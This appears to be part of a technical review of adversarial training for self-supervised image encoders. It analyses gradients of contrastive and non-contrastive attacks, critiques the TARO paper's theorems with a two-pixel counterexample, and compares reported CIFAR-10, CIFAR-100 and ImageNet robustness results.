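Differentiating the first part with respect to $z$ gives $-p/\tau$. Differentiating the logarithm gives a weighted average of $p$ and all the $n_k$, again divided by $\tau$, in which each vector's weight is its share of the sum inside the logarithm. Write $P_p$ for the partner's share. Collecting terms gives

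$$\nabla_z L=\frac{1-P_p}{\tau}\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k n_k-p\Big),\qquad w_k=\frac{e^{z\cdot n_k/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{z\cdot n_j/\tau}}.$$

*Model-Aware Contrastive Learning* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) derives the same formula. An attack follows the gradient to increase the loss, so it moves $z$ away from the partner and towards a weighted average of the negative examples. The weights $w_k$ add up to 1 and are largest for the negatives most similar to $z$. The factor at the front of the formula is small when the model already matches the pair easily. This slows ordinary training, as Huang and colleagues point out, but it does not weaken PGD, which uses only the sign of the gradient for each pixel value.

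If the attack raises the loss of a whole batch at once, each attacked view also serves as a negative example for the other images. According to *Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Examples* (2020), the attack then searches for difficult negative pairs as well as difficult positive ones.

Kim, Ha and colleagues write that contrastive learning "treats all positive and negative pairs equally", and blame this for weak attacks in contrastive methods too. Taken literally, this is wrong, because the positive example alone has as much weight as all the negative examples together, and the negatives' weights differ from one another. Wang and Liu show in *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss* (2020) that the negatives have equal weights only as the temperature approaches infinity. When they trained encoders with that equal-weight loss, the results were clearly worse than with the ordinary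 loss, unless they kept only the most similar negatives.

The statement can still be roughly right at the temperatures researchers use. Suppose a view has 1,022 negative examples, one with similarity 0.8 and the rest with similarity 0. At RoCL's temperature of 0.5, the similar one gets about 0.5% of the weight. That is five times an equal share, but the attack still moves mostly towards the average of the batch. At a temperature of 0.1, the same image would get 74%. A low temperature also has a drawback. The most similar negatives are, as Wang and Liu note, very likely to have similar content, and an attack that moves towards another image of the same class does not approach a class boundary.

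The negative examples must also lie unevenly around $z$ to change the attack's direction. If they covered the sphere evenly, their weighted average would, by symmetry, point along $z$. Moving $z$ along that line changes only its length, which doesn't affect cosine similarity, so the attack would push $z$ directly away from the partner, as it does without negative examples.

### The direction without negative examples

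If the loss is only $-z\cdot p$, its gradient is $-p$. Removing the part that changes only the length of $z$ leaves

$$-\big(p-(z\cdot p)\,z\big),$$

which points directly away from the partner. There is no term for other images. At each step the attack therefore has a definite direction, and "random" is not quite the right word for it. However, that direction depends on how two random augmentations of one image happened to differ, and it carries no information about where other classes lie. The loss is also the same at every point equally far from the partner, whether that point is next to another class or in an empty region.

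BYOL and SimSiam have a predictor, which complicates this comparison. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Equivalence of Siamese Self-Supervised Learning via A Unified Gradient Framework*, treat the predictor as a matrix $Q$ computed from the correlations among earlier outputs. With $z'$ as the target output, the gradient is then proportional to

$$-Q^\top z'+\lambda\sum_{v}\rho_v\,(z\cdot v)\,v,$$

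where $v$ runs over the outputs for earlier images, $\rho_v$ is the weight of each in a moving average, and $\lambda$ balances the two parts. The sum acts like a set of negative examples, although none appear in the loss. On this account, an attack on BYOL or SimSiam does respond to other images, through what the predictor has learned about them.

This probably doesn't help the attack much. The loss still depends only on the similarity between the prediction $Qz$ and the target $z'$, so the attack gains nothing extra by moving the representation near another image's. The analysis also assumes a linear predictor, but SimSiam and BYOL use small multi-layer networks.

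### Why comparing an image with itself needs a random start

Some label-free attacks compare the model's output for an image with its output for a perturbed copy. Before any perturbation, the two outputs are identical, so their difference is zero, the minimum. If the measure of difference is smooth, its gradient there is also zero, so PGD would compute $\mathrm{sgn}(0)=0$ for every pixel value and never change the image.

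Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, had to solve this problem for a method that uses the model's current class probabilities in place of a label. Let $D(r)$ be the divergence between the probabilities with and without a perturbation $r$. Both $D(0)$ and its gradient are zero, so for a small perturbation

$$D(r)\approx\tfrac12\,r^\top H r,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives at $r=0$. The best perturbation of a given Euclidean length points along the dominant eigenvector of $H$, the direction in which the output is most sensitive.

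Miyato and colleagues find that direction by starting with a random unit vector $d$, replacing it with $Hd$, and rescaling the result to length 1. Each repetition strengthens the dominant component. They avoid computing $H$ by using the gradient of $D$ at a tiny displacement along $d$, which is nearly proportional to $Hd$. One repetition was enough in their experiments. *Geometry-Aware Contrastive Learning for Few-Shot Automatic Modulation Recognition* (2026) uses the same derivation to perturb radio signals for contrastive learning.

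Repeated gradient steps therefore tend to turn different random starting points towards the encoder's most sensitive direction. However, the approximation does not determine the sign of that direction, because $r$ and $-r$ give the same value of $r^\top Hr$. *Understanding and Improving Virtual Adversarial Training* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2019) points this out, tries both signs and keeps the one with the larger true divergence.

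They also prove that, for a linear classifier with two classes, a small perturbation found by maximising the divergence always moves the image closer to the decision boundary. An attack can therefore move an image towards another class without labels or negative examples. This happens because the class probabilities change faster nearer the boundary, so a step towards it increases the divergence more than a step away. The result does not apply to SimSiam, because cosine similarity between two representations has no decision boundary.

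The attacks on BYOL and SimSiam compare two different views, so their gradient is usually not zero at the start. Gowal and colleagues still start from a random point within the perturbation budget, as PGD normally does. A contrastive attack would usually have a nonzero gradient even if it compared an image with itself, because its loss would still include the negative examples.

### Does the attack make smaller changes without negative examples?

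Kim, Ha and colleagues also give a mathematical argument, which concerns the size of the perturbation. They assume that a model generalises better to new attacks if training exposes it to a wider range of perturbations. They then simplify the problem to a linear model $f$ with one negative example $x_{\mathrm{neg}}$, and replace cosine similarity with absolute differences. The two attacks become

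$$\delta_{\mathrm{ss}}=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}|f(x)-f(x+\delta)|,$$

$$\delta_{\mathrm{con}}=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\Big(|f(x)-f(x+\delta)|-|f(x_{\mathrm{neg}})-f(x+\delta)|\Big).$$

Their Theorem 3.1 states that $\|\delta_{\mathrm{ss}}\|_\infty<\|\delta_{\mathrm{con}}\|_\infty$, meaning that the largest change to any pixel value is smaller without the negative example.

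A case with two-pixel images contradicts this. Let $f(x)=w\cdot x$ with $w=(1,-2)$, and let the attack change each pixel by at most 0.1. Suppose the image has $f(x)=0$ and a negative example has $f(x_{\mathrm{neg}})=1$. A perturbation $(\delta_1,\delta_2)$ shifts the output by $\delta_1-2\delta_2$, which can range from −0.3 to +0.3.

| Perturbation | Shift in output | Objective without the negative example | Contrastive objective |
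|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, −0.1) | +0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 |
| (−0.1, 0.1) | −0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 − 1.3 = −1.0 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 − 1.0 = −1.0 |

Without the negative example, the attack has two equally good solutions, one towards $x_{\mathrm{neg}}$ and one away from it. The contrastive attack has only the first. Each solution uses the full budget of 0.1, so the two attacks here differ in direction but not in size.

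The inequality can even reverse. If $f(x_{\mathrm{neg}})$ is 0.2, every shift between 0.2 and 0.3 maximizes the contrastive objective. A perturbation of about 0.067 per pixel value is then enough, while the attack without the negative example still needs 0.1.

The proof is wrong because it replaces the size of each perturbation with its squared objective, then compares the squared objectives. The size of the perturbation that maximises an objective is a different quantity from the objective's value.

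There is a further error in how the proof compares them. Write $a$ for the distance that the output moves and $b$ for its remaining distance from the negative example's output. The squared contrastive objective is

$$(a-b)^2=a^2-2ab+b^2.$$

Kim, Ha and colleagues drop the middle term because the perturbation is small, and conclude that the remainder is at least $a^2$. But a small perturbation also makes $a$ small, so the $a^2$ they keep is usually smaller than the term they drop. For the shift of +0.3, $a^2$ is 0.09 and $2ab$ is 0.42. Squaring also reverses the ranking in this example, because the objective is negative. Of all the allowed shifts, +0.3 gives the highest value of $a-b$ and the lowest value of its square.

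Real encoders are not linear, but both attacks probably use the full budget on them too. In *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*, Moon, An and Song (2019) ran PGD to convergence on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier, and most pixel values ended up changed by the maximum amount, up or down. They explain that each step uses a linear approximation of the loss, and a linear function on a box-shaped set reaches its maximum at a corner. They attacked a supervised loss, but the explanation does not depend on labels.

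The SimSiam baseline used ten steps of 2/255, which can move a pixel value by up to 20/255 in total. The allowed range is only 16/255 wide, so a value reaches the edge from any starting point if its gradient keeps the same sign. In the theorem, a perturbation's size is its largest change to any pixel value, so one such value among the 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 image makes the size equal to the budget.

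### Does aiming at another image make the changes larger?

As a remedy, Kim, Ha and colleagues propose aiming the attack at another image. Their Theorem 3.2 states that this makes the perturbation larger than that of the untargeted attack, again by the size of the largest pixel change. In the algorithm, the attack raises the similarity between the perturbed image and a target $x'$. But the theorem defines the perturbation as

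$$\delta_{\mathrm{target}}=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}|f(x+\delta)-f(x')|,$$

which maximises the distance from the target. The theorem therefore describes an attack that moves in the opposite direction from the one they use.

In the two-pixel example, suppose the target is the negative example with output 1. The theorem's formula gives a shift of −0.3, which leaves the output 1.3 away from the target's, while the algorithm's rule gives +0.3, which leaves it 0.7 away. Both use the full budget, so neither perturbation is larger than the untargeted attack's. If the target's output were 0.2, an attack moving towards it could reach it exactly with a perturbation of 0.067, smaller than the untargeted attack's 0.1.

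The proof assumes that the difference between the target and $x$ is larger than the perturbation, and concludes that the attacked image's output is further from the target's output than from the original image's. But images with very different pixels can have the same output. With $w=(1,-2)$, the images $(0,0)$ and $(2,1)$ both give 0, so if one is the original and the other is the target, the attacked image's output is always equally far from both. The next step repeats the mistake of inferring the size of a perturbation from the value of an objective.

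Because of these errors, the mathematical argument gives no reason to expect larger perturbations. Targeted attacks may still help, but any benefit must have another cause.

### When the direction could matter

The intuition still holds for the direction of the attack. The gradient of a contrastive attack contains information about other images, while nothing in an attack that only separates a positive pair steers it towards any one of them. In the two-pixel example, when the attack compares two different views, the random augmentation determines its direction. If the partner view has an output of −0.1 instead of 0, the best shift is +0.3, towards the negative example, and if the output is +0.1, the best shift is −0.3, away from that example.

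This is hard to reconcile with the other part of the argument, that attacks without negative examples are too uniform. In the example, these attacks produce perturbations in both directions, while the contrastive attack produces them in only one. If attacks without negative examples teach the model less, it is more likely because many of their perturbations are irrelevant to the classes.

But even irrelevant perturbations can be useful for training. In the linear model, the weight update is designed to reduce $|w\cdot\delta|$. The perturbations $(0.1,-0.1)$ and $(-0.1,0.1)$ give this quantity the same value and the same gradient with respect to $w$. Either one shrinks both weights towards zero, so training against one direction protects equally well against the other. The setting of the two theorems therefore can't explain why an attack in the wrong direction would produce a less robust model.

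A deep network might instead respond weakly to perturbations that lead into an empty region and strongly to those that lead towards a neighbouring class. Training on the first kind would then do little to protect it against the second. This is plausible, but neither theorem addresses it, and how much it matters depends on the encoder.

In RoCL's ablation, an attack on mean squared error worked about as well as the contrastive attack, so negative examples may matter more in the weight update than in the attack. If the direction of SimSiam's attack is the main problem, aiming it at other images should recover much of the lost robustness, even without negative examples in the weight update.

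## Does aiming the attack at another image close the gap?

Aiming the attack at another image closes the gap to RoCL and ACL, but not to later contrastive methods such as DynACL. When Kim, Ha and colleagues aimed SimSiam's training attack at other images, its AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 24.41% to 36.39%, about level with ACL's 35.97%. The new target may not have caused the whole rise, because the new method may also have changed the loss that updates the weights.

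Kim, Ha and colleagues (2022) first presented the method under the title *Targeted Adversarial Self-Supervised Learning*, and they call it TARO.

### How TARO picks a target and trains on the result

TARO looks for a target among the other images in the batch. Let $x$ be the image under attack and $x'$ a candidate, with encoder outputs $e$ and $e'$. The candidate's score is

$$S(x,x')=\frac{e\cdot e'}{\|e\|\,\|e'\|}+H(p'),$$

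where $p'$ is the predictor's output for the candidate and $H$ is an entropy. The similarity part favours images that the encoder already finds hard to tell apart from $x$. For the entropy part, TARO treats the entries of $p'$ as if they were scores for classes, so a candidate has high entropy when no entry stands out. Kim, Ha and colleagues want such candidates because studies of supervised training found that uncertain images near decision boundaries make useful adversarial examples. However, nothing in SimSiam's training gives the entries of $p'$ the meaning of classes.

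(The paper prints the entropy part as $\frac{p'}{\tau}\log\frac{p'}{\tau}$, without the usual minus sign. Taken literally, this would favour the least uncertain candidates. The text asks for the opposite, so the sign is probably a misprint.)

Before adding the two parts, the program rescales them to comparable sizes. It also sets the similarity between two views of the same image to −1, so that an image does not become its own target. It then chooses the candidate with the highest score as the target.

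Write $v_1$ and $v_2$ for the two views of $x$, $v'_2$ for a view of the target, and $\mathcal{L}(u,w)$ for SimSiam's loss on inputs $u$ and $w$. PGD then perturbs $v_1$ by the rule

$$\delta^{k+1}=\Pi_{\mathcal{S}}\Big(\delta^{k}-\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_{\delta^k}\mathcal{L}(v_1+\delta^{k},\,v'_2)\big)\Big).$$

Lowering SimSiam's loss moves the attacked view towards the target. The program attacks $v_2$ in the same way, using the target's other view. The budget, step size and number of steps are the same as for the untargeted baseline.

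With $\tilde v_1$ and $\tilde v_2$ as the attacked views, the weight update lowers

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TARO}}=\mathcal{L}(v_1,\tilde v_1)+\mathcal{L}(\tilde v_1,\tilde v_2)+\mathcal{L}(\tilde v_2,v_1).$$

All three inputs come from $x$, so the loss does not include the target image or push the two images apart. The first term compares a view with its own attacked copy. Gowal and colleagues avoided this kind of comparison in BYORL because it raised the risk of collapse. TARO's clean accuracy shows that it did not collapse, perhaps because SimSiam's stop-gradient holds one side of each comparison fixed.

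Choosing targets adds less than 5% to the training time. Kim, Ha and colleagues also present TARO as not needing large batches, but they trained it with batches of 512, the same size as for RoCL and ACL. A smaller batch would offer fewer candidate targets.

Petrov and Kwiatkowska define the same kind of targeted PGD for any encoder, not just SimSiam, and propose it for adversarial training. It matches a practical threat they describe, in which an attacker who can see a public encoder, but not the private classifier built on it, can fool the classifier by giving one image the representation of another.

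### The contrastive version

RoCL and ACL have no predictor, so TARO computes the entropy from the projection head's output. The attack then raises

$$\log\sum_{n}\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(z,z_n)/\tau\big)+\mathrm{sim}(z,z'),$$

where $z$, $z_n$ and $z'$ are the outputs for the attacked view, the negative examples and the target. (Kim, Ha and colleagues write the first part as SimCLR's loss with an empty set of positives, which would require the logarithm of zero. The expression here is what remains after removing the positive term.) The first part moves the view towards the batch's other images in general, and the second towards the target in particular. The partner view no longer repels it.

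TARO keeps RoCL's main loss for the weight update, with the partner view and the attacked view as positives. Its published algorithm leaves out only RoCL's second loss term, which had a weight of 1/256, so comparing RoCL with and without TARO mostly tests the change in attack.

### What the targeted attack gained

The table shows each method's accuracy in standard linear evaluation on CIFAR-10, first with its untargeted attack and then with TARO.

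| Method | Clean (%) | PGD (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BYOL | 72.65 → 84.52 | 16.20 → 31.20 | 0.01 → 22.01 |
| SimSiam | 71.78 → 74.87 | 32.28 → 44.71 | 24.41 → 36.39 |
| RoCL | 78.14 → 80.06 | 42.89 → 45.37 | 27.19 → 27.95 |
| ACL | 79.96 → 78.45 | 39.37 → 39.71 | 35.97 → 35.81 |

SimSiam gained almost 12 points under AutoAttack, and little of that gain comes from better clean accuracy. Of the images it classifies correctly without an attack, it now gets 48.6% right under AutoAttack, up from 34.0% and slightly above ACL's 45.0%. On the whole test set, DynACL's accuracy under AutoAttack is 45.04%, still more than eight points higher than SimSiam's.

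BYOL gained more, but its reimplemented baseline had failed almost completely. Gowal and colleagues trained BYOL with untargeted attacks and reached 41.30% in adversarial linear evaluation, compared with 29.91% for BYOL with TARO, though they used stronger attacks and a larger network. So a BYOL encoder can become robust without a targeted attack.

The contrastive methods hardly changed. RoCL gained 2.48 points under PGD but only 0.76 under AutoAttack, where ACL lost 0.16. Kim, Ha and colleagues describe the contrastive gains in their abstract as "less but consistent", which is true under PGD but not for ACL under AutoAttack.

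The non-contrastive methods also improve under adversarial linear evaluation. SimSiam's AutoAttack accuracy rose from 31.44% to 39.25%, and BYOL's from 4.49% to 29.91%. ACL scored 40.91% under this protocol in the DynACL experiments, close enough to SimSiam's new score that differences between laboratories could account for the gap.

SimSiam also improved by 6 to 18 points under the three other attacks that Kim, Ha and colleagues tried. RoCL improved by about one point under two of them and lost 3.7 points under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a small perturbation that causes an error.

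For CIFAR-100, and for transfer from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, only clean and PGD accuracy are available.

| Method | CIFAR-100, clean (%) | CIFAR-100, PGD (%) | Transfer, clean (%) | Transfer, PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoCL | 45.99 → 46.54 | 17.17 → 18.91 | 73.93 → 65.21 | 18.62 → 19.13 |
| SimSiam | 24.43 → 36.02 | 13.34 → 22.18 | 53.34 → 50.50 | 11.24 → 25.44 |

With TARO, SimSiam overtakes RoCL on robust accuracy in both settings. The lead might be wider under AutoAttack, which on CIFAR-10 lowered RoCL's score by about twice as much as SimSiam's. But SimSiam is still more than ten points behind on clean CIFAR-100 images and almost 15 behind in transfer, which is a large sacrifice for three to six points of robustness.

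TARO may not have caused RoCL's loss of nearly nine points of clean accuracy in transfer. The untargeted figures, 73.93% and 18.62%, are identical to those Kim, Tack and Hwang published in 2020, so the comparison is probably between an old run and a new one with different training settings.

### Any target, or the right target?

Kim, Ha and colleagues also trained with targets drawn at random from the batch. These results use PGD and standard linear evaluation on CIFAR-10.

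| Target | SimSiam, clean (%) | SimSiam, PGD (%) | RoCL, clean (%) | RoCL, PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.78 | 32.28 | 78.14 | 42.89 |
| Random | 73.25 | 42.85 | 79.26 | 43.45 |
| Selected by score | 74.87 | 44.71 | 80.06 | 45.37 |

The two families differ in how much they gain from having any target at all. A random target added 10.57 of SimSiam's 12.43 points, or 85% of the gain, but added only 0.56 points to RoCL. The selection rule added almost the same amount to each, 1.86 points to SimSiam and 1.92 to RoCL.

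A random target may work so well because CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so the target belongs to another class nine times out of ten. The attack is then aimed at that class without using a label. On the smaller CIFAR-5 dataset, random targets raised SimSiam's PGD accuracy from 36.53% to 47.58% and BYOL's from 4.34% to 31.62%.

The two parts of the score contribute unequally. Kim, Ha and colleagues trained SimSiam with each part alone.

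| Score | Clean (%) | PGD (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy only | 78.43 | 40.35 | 32.51 |
| Similarity only | 72.90 | 44.59 | 36.12 |
| Both | 74.06 | 44.71 | 36.39 |

(The clean accuracy of the full method is 74.06% here and 74.87% in the main results, although the robust figures are identical.)

Selecting targets by similarity alone came within 0.27 points of using the full score under AutoAttack. Selecting by entropy alone was 2.5 points less robust than random selection under PGD, though its clean accuracy was about five points higher. The entropy part therefore seems to trade robustness for clean accuracy, and someone who cared only about robustness could drop it.

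To see which images the score selects, Kim, Ha and colleagues used a supervised, adversarially trained model to classify the targets selected for airplane images. About a third were classified as ships or birds, the two classes that the model most often confuses with airplanes. Random selection would give about a fifth, so the score finds confusing classes, but not very reliably. This is consistent with its small advantage over random targets.

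### Why the contrastive methods gained so little

Kim, Ha and colleagues suggest that the target affects only the positive pair, which they expect to contribute about $1/N$ of the total loss for a batch size of $N$. Their formula for the attack does not support this, because it adds the similarity to the target without dividing it by the number of images. At RoCL's temperature of 0.5, the gradient with respect to $z$ from all the negative examples combined is at most twice as large as the gradient from the target, regardless of batch size.

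A simpler explanation is that the contrastive attack already moves towards other images. TARO's target is normally one of the negative examples, since both come from the same batch. TARO therefore changes how much one image counts in RoCL's attack, whereas it introduces other images into SimSiam's.

Changes to the attack that don't involve another image can affect RoCL more than TARO did. When Kim, Tack and Hwang attacked a view by comparing it with the unaugmented image instead of the partner view, RoCL's robust accuracy fell from 40.27% to 36.6%.

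Changing the strength of the attack may be more useful for contrastive methods. In *ASTrA*, Chhipa, Vashishtha and colleagues (2025) train a second network to choose the step size, number of steps and budget for each image. In a preliminary test on ACL, even random budgets between 3/255 and 14/255 slightly improved robustness over a fixed budget. The full method adds a loss that matches clean views with attacked ones, so its results reflect changes to both the attack and the weight update.

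### Did the baseline use the same training loss?

The same problem may affect TARO's results for SimSiam, because it is unclear from the paper and its code repository's README whether the untargeted baseline was trained with the three-term loss. Kim, Ha and colleagues label the rows of their main table by attack loss, which suggests that nothing else changed. But they introduce the targeted attack and the three-term loss together as one method, and never write out the baseline's training loss. The README gives commands for TARO's pre-training and for linear evaluation, but none for the untargeted baseline.

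If the SimSiam baseline used SimSiam's ordinary loss on one attacked and one clean view, TARO also added a second attacked view and two more comparisons to the loss. The BYOL comparison has a similar weakness. Its baseline is meant to reproduce BYORL, which has a two-term loss and never passes clean views through the online network. If BYOL with TARO used the three-term loss, its clean views could explain part of the 12-point rise in clean accuracy.

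Results from contrastive training suggest that additional views alone would not produce a gain as large as SimSiam's. In the AdvCL ablations, moving from one attacked and one clean view to two of each raised robust accuracy by only 1.39 points. If SimSiam behaves similarly, most of the 10.57 points from a random target came from aiming the attack. But SimSiam lacks negative examples and may depend more on the choice of views. Training SimSiam with the three-term loss and an untargeted attack would show how much of the gain came from aiming. The comparison between random and selected targets is more reliable, because both presumably used TARO's loss.

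The map showing untargeted adversarial examples close to clean images is weak evidence about the attack, because it comes from an encoder already trained with TARO. Kim, Tack and Hwang drew similar maps for the contrastive attack. The attacked images landed far from the originals on an ordinary SimCLR encoder, but close to them after RoCL training. An attacked image can therefore stay near its original because the encoder has become robust, whether or not the attack uses negative examples.

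Petrov and Kwiatkowska's overlap risk would be a better measure. For two images $x$ and $x'$, each attacked towards the other, it is the probability that the attacked $x'$ ends up closer to the clean $x$ than the attacked $x$ does. Measuring it on SimSiam encoders trained with and without targets would show directly whether TARO makes images harder to confuse.

### Separating the attack from the weight update

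TARO removes negative examples from the weight update but keeps something like them in the attack, which targets another image much as a contrastive attack uses a negative example. So even if the training losses were identical, TARO would not show that negative examples are irrelevant. Unlike a contrastive attack, TARO's basic attack uses only one other image and ignores the partner view.

A cleaner test would vary independently whether the attack uses other images and whether the training loss does. Published results cover all four combinations, but they come from two papers with different settings. The table gives PGD accuracy on CIFAR-10 under standard linear evaluation.

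| | Training loss without negative examples | Training loss with negative examples |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack without other images** | SimSiam, untargeted: 32.28% | RoCL, attack on mean squared error: 40.12%; on Manhattan distance: 21.05%; on cosine similarity: 9.30% |
| **Attack with other images** | SimSiam, random target: 42.85%; selected target: 44.71% | RoCL, contrastive attack: 40.27% |

The left column supports the idea that an attack needs other images. In the right column, negatives in the weight update seem to make up for their absence from the attack when the distance measure is mean squared error, but not when it is cosine similarity. Until someone explains why two nearly equivalent attacks gave such different results, this cell can support either conclusion. The difference remains when the test budget is doubled to 16/255, with 9.55% for the contrastive attack, 7.88% for mean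 squared error and 0.06% for cosine similarity.

The bottom row is better evidence about the weight update, because Kim, Ha and colleagues applied TARO in both columns and tested the results with AutoAttack. SimSiam reached 36.39%, ACL 35.81% and RoCL 27.95%. When all three attacks aimed at selected images, negative examples in the training loss brought no visible advantage, though the methods still differed in other ways, such as ACL's separate batch-normalisation parameters.

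Neither paper trained SimSiam against the ordinary contrastive attack, which would match RoCL's cell more closely than TARO does. This is feasible because the attack needs only the network's outputs for a batch, and the weight update could still use SimSiam's loss. If robust accuracy rose to about 43% under PGD with the baseline's training loss unchanged, the gain would come from including other images in the attack. If it stayed near 32%, TARO's gain would have to come from concentrating on a single target, dropping the partner view, or using the three-term loss.

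## How do negative examples affect the robustness of the representation itself?

Besides guiding attacks, negative examples shape the representation and may make it more fragile. This effect is simplest to study in encoders trained without attacks. Gupta, Akhtar and colleagues (2022) tested such encoders in *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility* and blamed their fragility on negative examples from the same class as the image they are contrasted with.

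### How false negatives could make an encoder fragile

SimCLR pushes an image away from every other image in the batch, including images of the same class. For example, it pushes apart photographs of two different dogs, although a classifier will later have to give them the same label. *Boosting Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning with False Negative Cancellation* (2020) calls such images false negatives. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, about 100 of the 1,022 negative examples in a batch of 512 images are false negatives.

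Gupta and colleagues argue in three steps. The first is that false negatives spread the images evenly over the representation space. With very many negative examples, SimCLR's loss approaches, up to a constant,

$$-\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\big[z\cdot z^{+}\big]+\mathbb{E}_{z}\log\mathbb{E}_{z^-}\big[e^{z\cdot z^{-}/\tau}\big],$$

where $z$, $z^+$ and $z^-$ are the representations of a view, its partner and a random other image, all of length 1. The first term pulls partners together. The second is lowest when the representations cover the whole sphere evenly. In the next step, an even spread leaves no empty space between classes. Finally, an attacker needs only a small perturbation to push an image across a boundary that has no gap around it.

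On CIFAR-10, a SimCLR encoder placed images of different classes on average 1.19 times as far apart as images of the same class. The ratio was 1.98 for a supervised contrastive encoder, whose loss uses labels to pull images of the same class together and push apart only images of different classes.

Gupta and colleagues also try to derive the difference mathematically, but the derivation fails. It compares the sphere's area per class with its area per image, which gives a ratio of $N/C$ for $N$ images and $C$ classes. On CIFAR-10 this ratio is 5,000, far above the measured 1.19. The area per image reflects the distance to the nearest neighbour, while the measured ratio uses average distances.

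Suppose a representation lies at distance $m$ from the class boundary, and a pixel change of size 1 moves it by at most $L$. An attack then needs a perturbation of at least $m/L$. Widening the gap between classes raises this bound only if $L$ grows by a smaller factor than $m$. An encoder that packs classes into tight clusters may have to change its output faster between them, which would increase $L$.

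### Robustness before any adversarial training

For a controlled comparison, Gupta and colleagues trained ResNet-50 encoders for 1,000 epochs with nearly identical augmentations and averaged the results over five runs. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The AutoAttack budget is 1/255, an eighth of the usual 8/255.

| Training loss | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
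|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised cross-entropy | 95.4 | 18.6 | 74.9 | 13.6 |
| Supervised contrastive | 95.5 | 24.3 | 76.3 | 11.9 |
| SimCLR | 92.7 | 13.7 | 68.9 | 8.7 |

SimCLR was the least robust on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, it still classified 14.8% of the images it had originally got right correctly under attack, compared with 25.4% for the supervised contrastive encoder. The gap was much smaller on CIFAR-100, at 12.6% against 15.6%. This fits the argument, because only about 1% of negatives are false on CIFAR-100. But the number of false negatives cannot be the only factor, since *Incremental False Negative Detection for Contrastive Learning* (2021) found that they reduced clean accuracy more on datasets with more classes.

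The comparison does not isolate the effect of false negatives, because the supervised contrastive loss also adds positive pairs from the same class. A cleaner test would use the labels only to delete false negatives from SimCLR's loss.

Gupta and colleagues also attacked published contrastive and non-contrastive ImageNet encoders. With ResNet-50 and perturbations of at most 0.25/255, AutoAttack left BYOL with 17.34% accuracy, a supervised model with 16.16%, SwAV with 10.81% and SimCLR with 4.41%. SwAV has no negative examples, but it forces images to divide evenly among its clusters, so its low accuracy suggests that the even spread reduces robustness. With vision transformers, the non-contrastive method DINO kept 51.46% accuracy and the contrastive method MoCoV3 kept 27.88%.

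Two contrastive models were also less robust than a supervised model on video. On the UCF101 dataset, the supervised model kept 12.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, while the contrastive models kept 4.0% and 3.7%, even though one of them was 16 points more accurate than the supervised model on clean videos.

Other researchers disagree about whether contrastive encoders are more fragile than supervised ones. Mehlman and Narayanan (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning Features*, found contrastive features more resistant to attack. Results also conflict for ordinary image corruptions, which are not designed to cause errors. *Joint Embedding vs Reconstruction* (2025) reports that SimCLR lost accuracy faster than a supervised model on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. But in *Is Self-Supervised Learning More Robust Than Supervised Learning?* (2022), self-supervised encoders were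 usually more robust to distorted brightness and shuffled patches. The same paper found that spreading out a supervised network's features made it more robust to corruption, so an even spread is not always harmful.

### Removing the false negatives

Without labels, a program has to guess which negatives are false. Gupta and colleagues drop a negative example from an image's loss when the cosine similarity between the two exceeds a threshold. Early in training the features are unreliable, so the threshold starts at 0.99 and falls to 0.7. They call this Adaptive False Negative Cancellation. (Their definition of the loss moves the dropped images to the positives, but the text rejects doing so, because early guesses are often wrong.)

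The table compares it with the two older methods on CIFAR-10, still without adversarial training. Incremental detection clusters the images and uses the clusters as pseudo-labels.

| Training | Clean (%) | FGSM, 16/255 (%) | AutoAttack, 1/255 (%) | AutoAttack, 2/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 92.7 | 13.4 | 13.7 | 4.3 |
| With false negative cancellation | 94.9 | 16.3 | 14.7 | 6.6 |
| With incremental detection | 95.1 | 18.8 | 15.1 | 7.1 |
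| With the adaptive threshold | 93.5 | 24.9 | 19.3 | 8.7 |
| Supervised contrastive | 95.5 | 31.8 | 24.3 | 11.5 |

The abstract says the method closes "up to 68%" of the gap between SimCLR and supervised contrastive learning. That figure is for FGSM, the single-step attack, at 16/255, and is based on relative losses of accuracy, which were 86% for SimCLR, 73% with the method and 67% for supervised contrastive learning. In plain accuracy, the method closed 63% of the gap under that attack and 53% under AutoAttack at 1/255. A figure of 72% for AutoAttack at 2/255 seems to come from rounding, since the accuracies in the table give 63% by the same relative measure. The method completely closed the gap with ordinary supervised training, which scored 18.6% under AutoAttack at 1/255.

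The older methods raised clean accuracy more and robustness less. If false negatives were the only problem, clean accuracy and robustness should probably have improved together. The adaptive threshold also removes images of other classes that the encoder finds similar, so its benefit may not come entirely from removing false negatives.

Gupta and colleagues then added the method to adversarial training. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, RoCL rose from 40.8% to 43.1% and ACL from 39.8% to 41.3%. The abstract's "about 5%" gain is again relative. The RoCL baseline is more than 12 points above the scores other groups measured, so the absolute figures are hard to compare with theirs. The improvements, however, come from matched runs. Encoders trained without attacks scored 0.0% at this budget, so adversarial training accounts for roughly 40 points and removing false negatives adds about two.

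### Seven self-supervised models on ImageNet

Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025) ran a broader test of published encoders in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*. They attacked seven self-supervised ResNet-50 models and a supervised one with 18 image-specific attacks, which compute a new perturbation for each image, and 16 universal attacks, which apply the same perturbation to every image. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet in per cent.

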